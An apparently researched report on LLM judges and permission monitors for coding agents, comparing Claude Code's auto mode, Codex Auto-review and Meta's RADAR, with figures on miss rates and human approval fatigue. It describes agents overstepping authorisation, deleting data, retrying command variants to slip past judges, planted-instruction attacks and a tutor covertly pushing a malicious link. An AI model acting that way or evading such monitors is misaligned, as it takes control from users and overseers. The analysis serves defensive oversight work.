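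Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, studied which errors extra compute removes. Two models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, each scored their own answers to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems. The measure was ranking error, the share of pairs in which a wrong answer scored at least as high as a correct one. If the judge ranks a particular pair wrongly with probability p, its expected error can be split into two parts:

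p = p² + p(1 − p).

The squared bias is p², and the variance, p(1 − p), measures how much the ranking changes between runs. If p is 50%, both are 0.25. If the judge always gets the pair wrong, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is zero, so running the judge again won't help.

As the judges used more compute, the variance generally kept falling, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error as compute grew further. They also developed a better way to use the compute, in which the judge repeatedly scores small random groups of answers together. With 128 answers to choose from, accuracy was still an average of 14.3 percentage points below a perfect judge's.

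This limits how far extra compute can raise the ROC curve. If the judge consistently scores a bad answer above a good one, any threshold that passes the good answer also passes the bad one. Once the bias has levelled off, the developer needs a different judge or better information to raise the curve further.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a case in which a simple statistical classifier outperformed language-model judges at finding runs where an agent claimed success but had actually failed. When each method could flag 10% of runs, the strongest judge, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught 13% of the false successes, compared with about 10% for random flagging. The classifier, which was based on the words in the record, caught 72%, and half its flags were correct. It took about a millisecond per run, while the judge took four seconds. The judges seem to have given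 too much weight to the agents' confident wording, and longer reasoning might only have produced longer explanations of why the agent had succeeded.

Escalation works differently because it sends the judge's possible errors to a person for review. In the report's first example, the person corrected 42 errors but also had to review 58 cases that the judge already had right.

The trade-off is much worse when problems are rare. In the example with a million actions, the judge misses only one bad action among the 989,902 it passes. Sending a person the 1% of passed actions the judge is least sure about would add about 9,900 cases and 825 hours of work a day, to find at most one problem. Escalation can still prevent many wrongful blocks in this situation.

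### Real faults that graders count as false alarms

All these error rates assume that someone knows which flags are correct. When a judge is stronger than the people grading it, they may reject correct findings. Suppose a weak code reviewer reports 50 bugs, 35 of which are real and easy to recognise. A stronger reviewer reports 100, of which 80 are real, but graders recognise only 60 of the real ones. Measured precision is then 70% for the weak reviewer and 60% for the strong one, even though the strong one's true precision is 80%.

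OpenAI's experience suggests that human graders can mistake correct comments for false alarms. Trębacz said in a talk that even very experienced engineers struggle to grade comments on code they don't maintain. Several times she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and only after an hour of investigating did she find that "Codex was right and I was the fool". A grader who spends five minutes on each comment would have recorded those as false alarms.

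Automatic grading has the same weakness. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined cases where judges had rejected code that passed its tests. In a few, the code was wrong and the tests had missed the fault, but most of the rejections were the judges' mistakes. A third involved invented faults, such as complaints about statements that weren't in the code, and another 19% came from misreading the code. These were older models, but a developer still can't assume that a strong judge is right whenever it disagrees with the graders.

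To check the grades, the developer can take a random sample of the rejected findings and have someone who knows the code spend much longer on each. This matters most if the developer is training the judge on the grades, because marking a real fault as a false alarm would teach the judge to stop reporting the faults that people find hardest to see.

### Why OpenAI prefers precision in code review

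Trębacz and colleagues designed OpenAI's deployed code reviewer to keep false alarms low first, and to increase recall only where that didn't make it less reliable. They want it to show findings that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

Here P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, C_saved is the loss that fixing the problem would prevent, C_human verification is the effort of checking the finding, and C_false alarm is the further damage if it is wrong. Suppose checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. The finding is worth showing if P(correct) is above 15 / (C_saved + 10), with C_saved in minutes.

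| Time saved if the finding is right | Minimum probability for showing it |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Never worth showing |
| 8 minutes | 83% |
| 1 hour | 21% |
| 100 hours | 0.25% |

A correct comment can still be unhelpful, for the reason given in the first row. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook, which may not be worth the time it takes to read about.

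The formula considers each finding separately, so it leaves out how false alarms affect the way programmers treat later findings. In the last row, a finding that could save 100 hours is worth showing even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. But a programmer who has checked dozens of such warnings without finding a real problem may ignore the next one, and then it saves nothing. False alarms also take up more time in total at the reviewer's scale. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external code changes a day. If one in ten received a false comment that took five minutes to dismiss, programmers would lose over 800 hours a day.

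When people compared AI code reviewers on open-source projects, comments from the specially trained GPT-5-Codex were less likely to be wrong or unimportant than comments from GPT-5 when it saw only the changed lines. The assessors didn't maintain these projects, so they may have rejected some correct comments. In everyday use, more than 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive, but these reactions don't measure how many bugs it missed.

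Trębacz and colleagues prefer the opposite balance in training, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer problems, since nobody has to read the alarms. They warn that a single judge used for both purposes could fail at both. A model trained too hard to pass an over-sensitive check may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code, which would frustrate its users.

A training judge can be too sensitive to be useful. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, a monitor trained on examples of models giving in to misleading cues missed very little, but it wrongly flagged 64% to 93% of harmless responses, depending on the test category. If such a judge flags all eight attempts in a group, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. If it flags every deletion, the agent learns never to delete anything, even when the programmer asks it to.

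### When a single miss is too costly

OpenAI chose the opposite balance for a deployed product where the possible harm was much greater. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the monitors for help with biological weapons favour high recall, even though they will sometimes block safe uses. A fast classifier first flags content related to biology, with a threshold chosen to catch at least 95% of it. A reasoning model then decides whether the flagged content is dangerous.

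| Monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier, finding biology-related content | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model, finding dangerous content in difficult cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The reasoning model's test cases included attacks that had fooled an earlier version, so its recall on ordinary attempts may well be higher. Its precision in real use could be much lower than 64.7%, because very few people who ask about biology want to build a weapon.

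This choice fits OpenAI's formula for code review. A wrongly blocked biology student loses an answer and perhaps some time, while a missed request could in the worst case contribute to many deaths. When C_saved is that large, even a small chance that a flag is correct justifies raising it. OpenAI also planned to give vetted researchers less restricted access, which reduces the harm from false alarms without making the monitor more permissive for everyone else.

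Recall on each message matters less if an attacker has to get many messages past the monitor. OpenAI expects that someone would have to question the model for weeks or months to cause severe harm. A monitor that catches only half of dangerous messages would let ten in a row through about once in a thousand attempts, if its errors were independent. The errors may not be independent, since a trick that works once can often work again. An agent that deletes data needs to get past the judge only once. PocketOS lost its database and backups in a single call, leaving no later action for a monitor to catch.

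Developers can accept more false alarms if each one does less damage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a long-running agent and ask the user to review what the agent has done. If the alarm was false, the user lets the agent continue. OpenAI deliberately made the first version conservative, then adjusted it to interrupt people less often. A pause is much easier to tolerate than a permanent block, though an agent that pauses overnight may still lose hours of work.

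A developer can also set a low threshold only for the actions where a miss would be worst. Suppose 10,000 of the million daily actions are irreversible, and these include 50 of the 100 bad ones. If the judge catches 99% of those 50 with a 5% false positive rate, it produces about 550 alerts a day, which take reviewers around 46 hours. Applying the same false positive rate to all million actions would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day and over 4,000 hours of review.

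## Two deployed reviewers of coding agents

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer coding agents that send riskier actions to a judge model instead of the programmer. Anthropic published the design of Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026, and OpenAI described Auto-review in April. Checking only the actions that seem able to do real damage saves compute and reduces interruptions, but actions that the judge never checks can also cause harm.

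### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Anthropic has auto mode handle each proposed action in this order:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, along with specific commands that the user has approved in advance. Very broad approvals, such as permission to run any Python script, stop applying in auto mode, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the judge.
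2. The agent can also write and edit files inside the project folder without a check. The programmer can review and undo these edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.
3. Everything else goes to the judge, including web requests and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The judge first gives a one-token answer, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the answer is to allow the action, it runs.
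4. If the answer is to block it, the same model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before giving a final verdict.
5. If the final verdict is also to block, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the run.

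In Anthropic's tests, the judge worked best when it saw only the user's messages and the agent's actions, a restriction that also helps protect it from manipulation. It did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request when it also saw the agent's explanations and the output of earlier commands. When it saw only the actions, it missed the fewest bad ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

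The judge is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. In the disk-space case, the programmer never named "old_exports", so the judge should block the deletion. The agent could then delete something safer or ask about the folder.

### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
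|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and the rates for real actions apply.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
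|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 8,490 | 400 |
| Dangerous actions caught | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| Precision | 1.1% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 8,090 false alarms and adds about ten misses. This is worthwhile if a miss does less than about 780 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes up five minutes of a programmer's time, the average miss would have to do less harm than the loss of about 65 hours of that time. Deleting a test branch would usually do less harm than that, but losing a production database could do far more.

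A false alarm in auto mode usually takes up much less than five minutes, because the agent tries something else. If that takes ten seconds, the break-even point falls to about two hours, which makes the second stage harder to justify for irreversible commands. But with the first stage alone, false alarms would also bring an agent to the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions on average, compared with 5,000 with both stages.

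Even a perfect second stage would catch only 93 of the dangerous actions, since it doesn't review the seven that the first stage passed. To catch more, Anthropic would have to improve the first stage or run the reasoning on every action.

The miss rate is also very uncertain, because the 17% comes from only nine misses in 52 actions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so the judge might catch from 70 to 91 of the 100 dangerous actions. The first stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 of the 52 actions, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The false positive rate is much more precise, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

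The confidence interval doesn't account for how Anthropic found the 52 actions. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that everyone overlooked, and the judge may be more likely to miss those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, the judge might take "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried changing the judge's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. The user could say in a few seconds whether they had agreed, but the judge allows the action without checking with them.

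### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. It needs approval to do anything outside those limits. With Auto-review, a separate agent decides whether to approve the request. Trębacz and colleagues used GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort for this reviewer, and they illustrate its effect with figures from OpenAI's internal use:

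- Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.
- The reviewer checked the other 720 and approved 713.
- It denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of these denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Without Auto-review, all 720 requests would have interrupted the user. The numbers depend on the task and the sandbox's settings, but in this illustration the sandbox does most of the filtering.

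The sandbox's boundary also determines what Auto-review can miss. Auto-review would check the deletion of "old_exports" only if the folder were outside the area that Codex may change. Claude Code's judge would check a shell command to delete the folder even if it were inside that area.

Trębacz and colleagues report several recall figures:

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Synthetic cases of an agent overstepping its instructions | 90.3% |
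| Synthetic attacks through planted instructions, three main categories | 99.3% |
| The same attacks, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a test of monitors | 96.1% |

They attribute most of the misses in the third row to cases that weren't serious enough to block. The fourth row counts a whole run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, which is easier than catching a particular action. These figures don't show that Auto-review is better than auto mode, because Anthropic's 83% recall comes from real cases and OpenAI's results come largely from synthetic ones.

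The reviewer agreed with users on 99.1% of the real requests they had approved. If the users were always right, its false positive rate on those requests was 0.9%. But users who approve requests out of habit will sometimes approve bad ones, so the reviewer may have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible comments, and relevant commands and their output, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. It could therefore learn that a folder holds the only copy of the accounts, but it can also read planted instructions and persuasive comments.

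People and AI systems testing Auto-review found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect a system of this kind ever to guarantee security, and they warn against relying on it to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its aims. Such a model could make its request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Why an outside test found 81% misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its release and found that it missed 81% of unauthorised actions, far more than Anthropic's figure of 17%. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. Each task included targets that the agent was allowed to change and similar ones that it had to leave alone. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812"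 when someone else also had a job for that ticket.

The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus labeled each action by comparing it with a fixed list of permitted targets, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The judge did not receive 93 of the actions because they were file edits inside the project folder.

| Actions | Unauthorised | Allowed anyway | False negative rate | Authorised | Blocked | False positive rate |
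|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the judge | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 69 | 22 | 31.9% |
| File edits that skipped the judge | 51 | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 111 | 22 | 19.8% |

The file edits account for part of the difference from Anthropic's figure. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often instead edited the project file that listed them. A company that controls live systems through files in its projects could have the same problem. Most programmers' projects are probably less exposed, because an edit to ordinary source code is easier to undo.

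Most of the remaining difference comes from the choice of tasks. Anthropic collected cases from ordinary work in which an agent had noticeably overstepped. Ji and colleagues deliberately made the limits hard to identify, and they say the two rates are not directly comparable. Their 81% is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode misses dangerous actions in everyday use.

The test result is still worrying. The judge blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it checked and 32% of the authorised ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart, and changing its threshold would not have fixed that.

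### Missing rules and stronger judges

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with a third product, Qwen Code. Claude Code's judge missed 54% of the unauthorised actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. Again, none blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

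The main reason was that 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of earlier commands. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this, so no judge could have worked out the rule with certainty.

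Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had each judge assess the same actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False positive rate, original request | False positive rate, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's first figure is 67% here and 54% in the original run because the judge's verdicts varied between runs. The judge reviewed the same 24 unauthorised actions three times and missed 13, then 10, then 16.

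Stronger judges helped much less than clearer requests. When Yang and colleagues replaced Codex's GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. In Qwen Code, a stronger model missed 26 of 35, and the original missed 25. In Claude Code, replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5.5 reduced misses from ten to one out of 24, but Opus refused every request for second-stage reasoning, and Claude Code blocks an action when the judge gives no verdict. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the same replacement raised false alarms from 23 to 134.

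Yang and colleagues tested nine models as judges with a common set of instructions and found that including the output of earlier commands helped only when the rules were also stated. With the original requests, the models missed 58% of unauthorised actions on average, and 62% when the output was included. Stating the rules reduced misses to 9%, and adding the output then reduced them to 2%.

Command output matters because a command may identify a job only by a number. Even if a judge is told that the user wants to cancel only their own jobs, it can't check a command that cancels job 4812 without seeing who owns that job. With the rules stated, judges still missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations without the output, compared with 4% with it. This is a drawback of Anthropic's decision to hide command output from its judge.

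Codex's reviewer rates authorisation and risk separately, and it sometimes approved unauthorised actions even after giving them a low authorisation rating. In one run with the rules stated, it gave 76 of 84 unauthorised actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, mostly because the effects seemed small or reversible. These 16 would have been good cases to pass to the user, since the reviewer had already identified that authorisation was missing.

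Stating the rules also changed what the agents did. When all three repeated the tasks with the rules in the request, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. The rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy programmer's instructions often won't be. But the result suggests asking one question at the start, such as whether to delete only the user's own files, could prevent many difficult judgments later.

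### Changes since the first versions

Anthropic has expanded auto mode since March. In August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and on 22 October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. According to Anthropic's November documentation, it is the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The default judge is now Claude Sonnet 5, which replaced Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's servers can also run the check, and if they return no verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks that action.

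The judge also receives more facts than it did in March. Claude Code's own software looks them up, so the judge gets some of the missing context without reading everything the agent has read. The facts include which changes the programmer hasn't yet committed to version control, if a command could discard unsaved work, and whether the destination is public or private, if the agent is about to upload code. The judge should now refuse a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for them.

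Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve it. On a separate set Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks are more malicious than agents' normal behavior, so this rate doesn't replace the earlier 17%. In another test, with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%.

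Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the July versions of both products against planted instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These results are weak evidence of which company has the better judge, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models even with permission checks turned off. Without checks, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review was associated with a reduction of more than two thirds.

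OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results in August, so the 5.83% may be out of date. Yang and colleagues tested a later version of Codex, whose reviewer still missed most unauthorised actions when the request left out the rules.

### How the two products differ from the proposal

Both products limit how much the judge reasons. Auto mode reasons only about actions that its quick check has flagged, and Auto-review uses little reasoning on the small share of actions that leave the sandbox. Neither product requires the judge to be stronger than the agent. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 judged the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5.

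The bigger difference is that both products normally turn to the user after repeated denials, not when the judge reports that it is unsure. OpenAI sets limits similar to auto mode's, interrupting Codex after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. After a single denial, the agent decides whether to ask the user or try something else.

Counting denials is a reasonable way to stop an agent that keeps pushing towards the same harmful result, but the agent may get a command past the judge before it reaches the limit. Suppose it tries different versions of a dangerous command, and the judge has a 17% chance of missing each one. The chance that the judge blocks the first three is 0.83³, or about 57%, so the agent has a 43% chance of getting at least one through before the limit stops it. With OpenAI's recall of 90.3% on overstepping, that chance would be 26%. The real chances could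 be higher or lower, because a judge that blocks one version is more likely to block a similar one, while an agent may learn from each refusal.

The limits count only denials, so they also don't help if the judge confidently makes a single mistake, such as allowing the command that deletes the only copy of the accounts. Users can partly protect themselves with fixed rules. In Claude Code, they can require an approval prompt for particular commands, and auto mode will still show it. After a denial, Codex users can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

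### RADAR: passing code changes to people by risk

Meta reviews changes to its code with a system that is closer to the proposal. The number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and people were reviewing a smaller share of them within 24 hours. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR, which approves low-risk changes and sends the others to people.

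A change written by an AI agent usually has to pass three checks. First, fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial reporting laws, and changes from sources Meta hasn't approved. A statistical model then estimates the risk that the change will cause a serious failure in Meta's live systems. Finally, a language model reads the code. The change passes this check only if the model places every part of it in a safe category (such as removing unused code), finds no sign of risk, and gives a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If any check fails, a person reviews the change.

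The risk limit depends on where the change came from. For automated tasks with a good safety record, the safest 50% of changes can qualify. The limit is 20% for other AI sources and, by default, 5% for code written by people. A type of task handled by Meta's code-editing agent stays in the system only if it has caused no serious failures in the past 60 days. Approved AI changes also wait for a set time before they take effect, so a person can still reject them.

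RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them (62%) into Meta's code. Programmers later reverted these changes a third as often as changes outside RADAR, and the rate of serious failures was a fiftieth as high. Median review time was 35% lower than for changes reviewed by people.

The safety figures don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because it selects the changes least likely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause serious failures. The remaining 90% would contain 40% of the harmful changes, so their failure rate would be 13.5 times lower than that of the flagged changes, even before any language model had read them.

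Meta later raised one of its risk limits from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. RADAR's approval rate afterwards was 60.3%, and Adams and colleagues saw no sign that safety had suffered. They don't report the earlier approval rate, and other parts of the system were also changing, so the effect of the new limit is unclear.

Meta can send many changes to people because a code change can wait for a reviewer, while a coding agent may have to stop until someone answers. A faulty change is also usually easier to undo than a deleted database. RADAR's use of the judge's confidence is the part most relevant to the proposal, but Adams and colleagues don't report how often low confidence alone sent a change to a person. Their results therefore don't show how much using confidence helped, as distinct from the fixed rules and the risk model.

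## What humans add to the cases they are given

A question that is hard for a model may be just as hard for a person, and the person may not read it carefully. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) describes a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Escalation could still work if the cases the judge is unsure about are the ones where people are better than the AI.

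### Fact-checking with people as backup

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, looked for such cases in fact-checking. Their judge, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and decided whether the sentence was accurate. It checked each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority. Paid raters from a general pool checked the same sentences, and trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels.

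The judge was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among five or six of them. But on the 280 sentences where the judge's confidence was 62% or lower, the judge was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences and the judge's on all the others gave an accuracy of 89.3%, better than either alone.

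The gain is about 30 more correct verdicts. At their average speed of 25 sentences an hour, the raters would need about 61 hours for the 280 sentences, or about two hours for each extra correct verdict. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which tends to overstate it. The combination beat the judge again on new ratings, but these were of the same sentences.

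They then tested whether the judge's work could help people with these low-confidence sentences. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of that work, and one group saw none. The table shows individual raters' accuracy for three of the ten groups. The last figure in the table is an estimate from the other two in its row.

| What raters saw | All low-confidence sentences | Judge's verdict right | Judge's verdict wrong |
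|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the judge | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the judge's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the judge's reasoning and verdict did very well when the judge was right but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. This over-reliance also appeared when raters saw only the verdict and the confidence score. Raters who saw quotations without a verdict did better than unaided raters when the judge was right and no worse when it was wrong. Another group read a case for "accurate" and a case for "inaccurate", and did no better than unaided raters. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, so many may have skipped it.

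With the quotations, a majority vote on the 280 sentences reached 84.5% accuracy, which raised the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of that improvement, because this round admitted people who had taken part before. In a later round, more experienced raters scored 74.1% on these sentences without help. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. In a separate experiment, a bonus for accurate answers did not eliminate over-reliance.

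### A broader test with almost no gain

Rishub Jain also directed a test on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 items, including factual questions, long stories, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and records of AI assistants that might be deceiving someone. They dropped one set that the AI, GPT-5-mini, answered almost perfectly, and used the remaining 1,586 items to test rules for dividing the work between the AI and people. They set the rules' thresholds on 40% of these items and measured the results on the other 952.

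GPT-5-mini alone scored 68.9%, a majority vote of people scored 49.9%, and the best combination scored 69.3%. The combination's gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone is about four items, far too few to distinguish from chance. The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of items. A perfect rule for dividing the work could therefore have added at most about nine points, and the rules actually used found almost none of those items.

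Xu and colleagues also looked at the items where the AI was least confident in each set of tasks. On 122 of these, they compared people working alone with people who saw the AI's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each.

| Who answered | All 122 items | 46 items the AI got right | 76 items the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People with two suggested answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
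| AI alone | 37.7% | 100% | 0% |

People working alone did worse than the AI on the items that a confidence threshold would have escalated to them. With the AI's suggestions, they did as well as it did, mostly because they adopted its correct answers. When the AI was wrong, its suggestions made no statistically significant difference to how well participants did, and they adopted a wrong suggestion 61% of the time.

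In another version, the AI broke each item into smaller questions and people answered only the ones it was unsure about. This helped with long stories and with questions that combined several facts, but every final answer about deception was wrong. A judge that chooses what to ask people can leave out the question that matters. In one conversation, an AI tutor had secretly tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini broke the conversation into ten questions about gardening, the subject of the lesson, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

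### Why the results differ

In the first study, on fact-checking, the majority vote of human raters trailed the AI by 7 points, compared with 19 in the broader test. Anyone with a search engine can check many factual claims, and the sentences Jain's judge was unsure about were only somewhat harder for people. Graduate-level chemistry is difficult for the AI and nearly impossible for most lay raters, so the items on which the AI had low confidence were often ones that both got wrong.

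The part of the broader test most like fact-checking was a set of 180 questions that required searching for facts. On these, the combination scored 88.3% and the AI alone 86.7%, a gain of 1.6 points, the same as in Jain's study. Three of the four extra correct answers in the broader test came from this set and one from graduate-level science. There was no gain on the other six sets. Three answers are weak evidence, but they suggest that the type of task matters more than any difference in method.

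The judge's confidence also has to help predict where a person would do better. Over the whole mix of tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.80. A developer can use this to predict where the AI is likely to fail, but not where a person would do better. On the deception tasks, the AUROC was about 0.50, so low confidence didn't even identify the AI's errors. Two of the rules that Xu and colleagues tried also used people's own confidence, which requires someone to answer each question before the system decides whether to use their answer. Even those rules gained no more than 0.4 points.

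For a judge of coding agents, the deception results are more worrying. In one set, people and the AI read records of agents that might be sabotaging routine office work and said whether the behaviour was suspicious. The AI was right on 57.8% of the records and the people on 42.2%. But these people were lay raters reading about unfamiliar systems, and a programmer reviewing a command in their own project knows much more.

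### Approval fatigue

In both studies, people were paid to concentrate on the question in front of them. A programmer who approves an agent's commands is usually trying to get other work done, and may see dozens of harmless requests before a dangerous one. A study Anthropic published in August 2026 measured how well 1,053 paid testers reviewed commands under these conditions.

A research company recruited the testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

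Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. If a tester had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

Even early in a session, testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands, and after they had seen 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the drop.

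The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had no files of their own to lose. A programmer might be more careful with a real company's accounts. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. It also sells the product that did better, and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

The biggest limit here is that the prompts were routine. Nothing marked the dangerous command as doubtful, and testers had good reason to expect another harmless one. Under the two-part proposal, a person would see only the uncertain commands, perhaps with a reason for the doubt. The 13.6% figure is good evidence against asking people to approve everything, but we can't use it to estimate how many bad commands they would catch in a short queue of doubtful cases.

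People seem more willing to object to some kinds of request than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, but only 3% of requests to run individual commands. The 39% doesn't measure errors caught, since a user may reject a sound plan because they want something else, but it suggests that people will engage with questions about the overall direction of the work.

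Many programmers avoid frequent permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks at some point or set shell commands to run without approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people gave up reviewing prompts because they were rushed, tired or given too much to read. People may therefore keep approving requests more out of habit than trust.

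This habit contributes to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file.

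### The cost rule with a reviewer who makes mistakes

The earlier cost rule assumed that the programmer always answers correctly. To relax this, let h be the share of bad commands that the person catches, and suppose for now that they never refuse a harmless one. As before, a missed problem costs 100 minutes, a false alarm 5 and a question 1, and p is the probability that the command is bad. Asking then costs

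1 + 100p(1 − h),

because the person still lets some bad commands through. Letting the command run costs 100p, so asking is cheaper when p is above 1/(100h). Blocking costs 5(1 − p), so asking is cheaper when p is below 4/(105 − 100h).

| Share of bad commands the person catches | Risks at which asking is cheapest |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% to 80% |
| 95% | 1.1% to 40% |
| 80% | 1.3% to 16% |
| 50% | 2.0% to 7.3% |
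| 30% | 3.3% to 5.3% |
| 21% or less | None |

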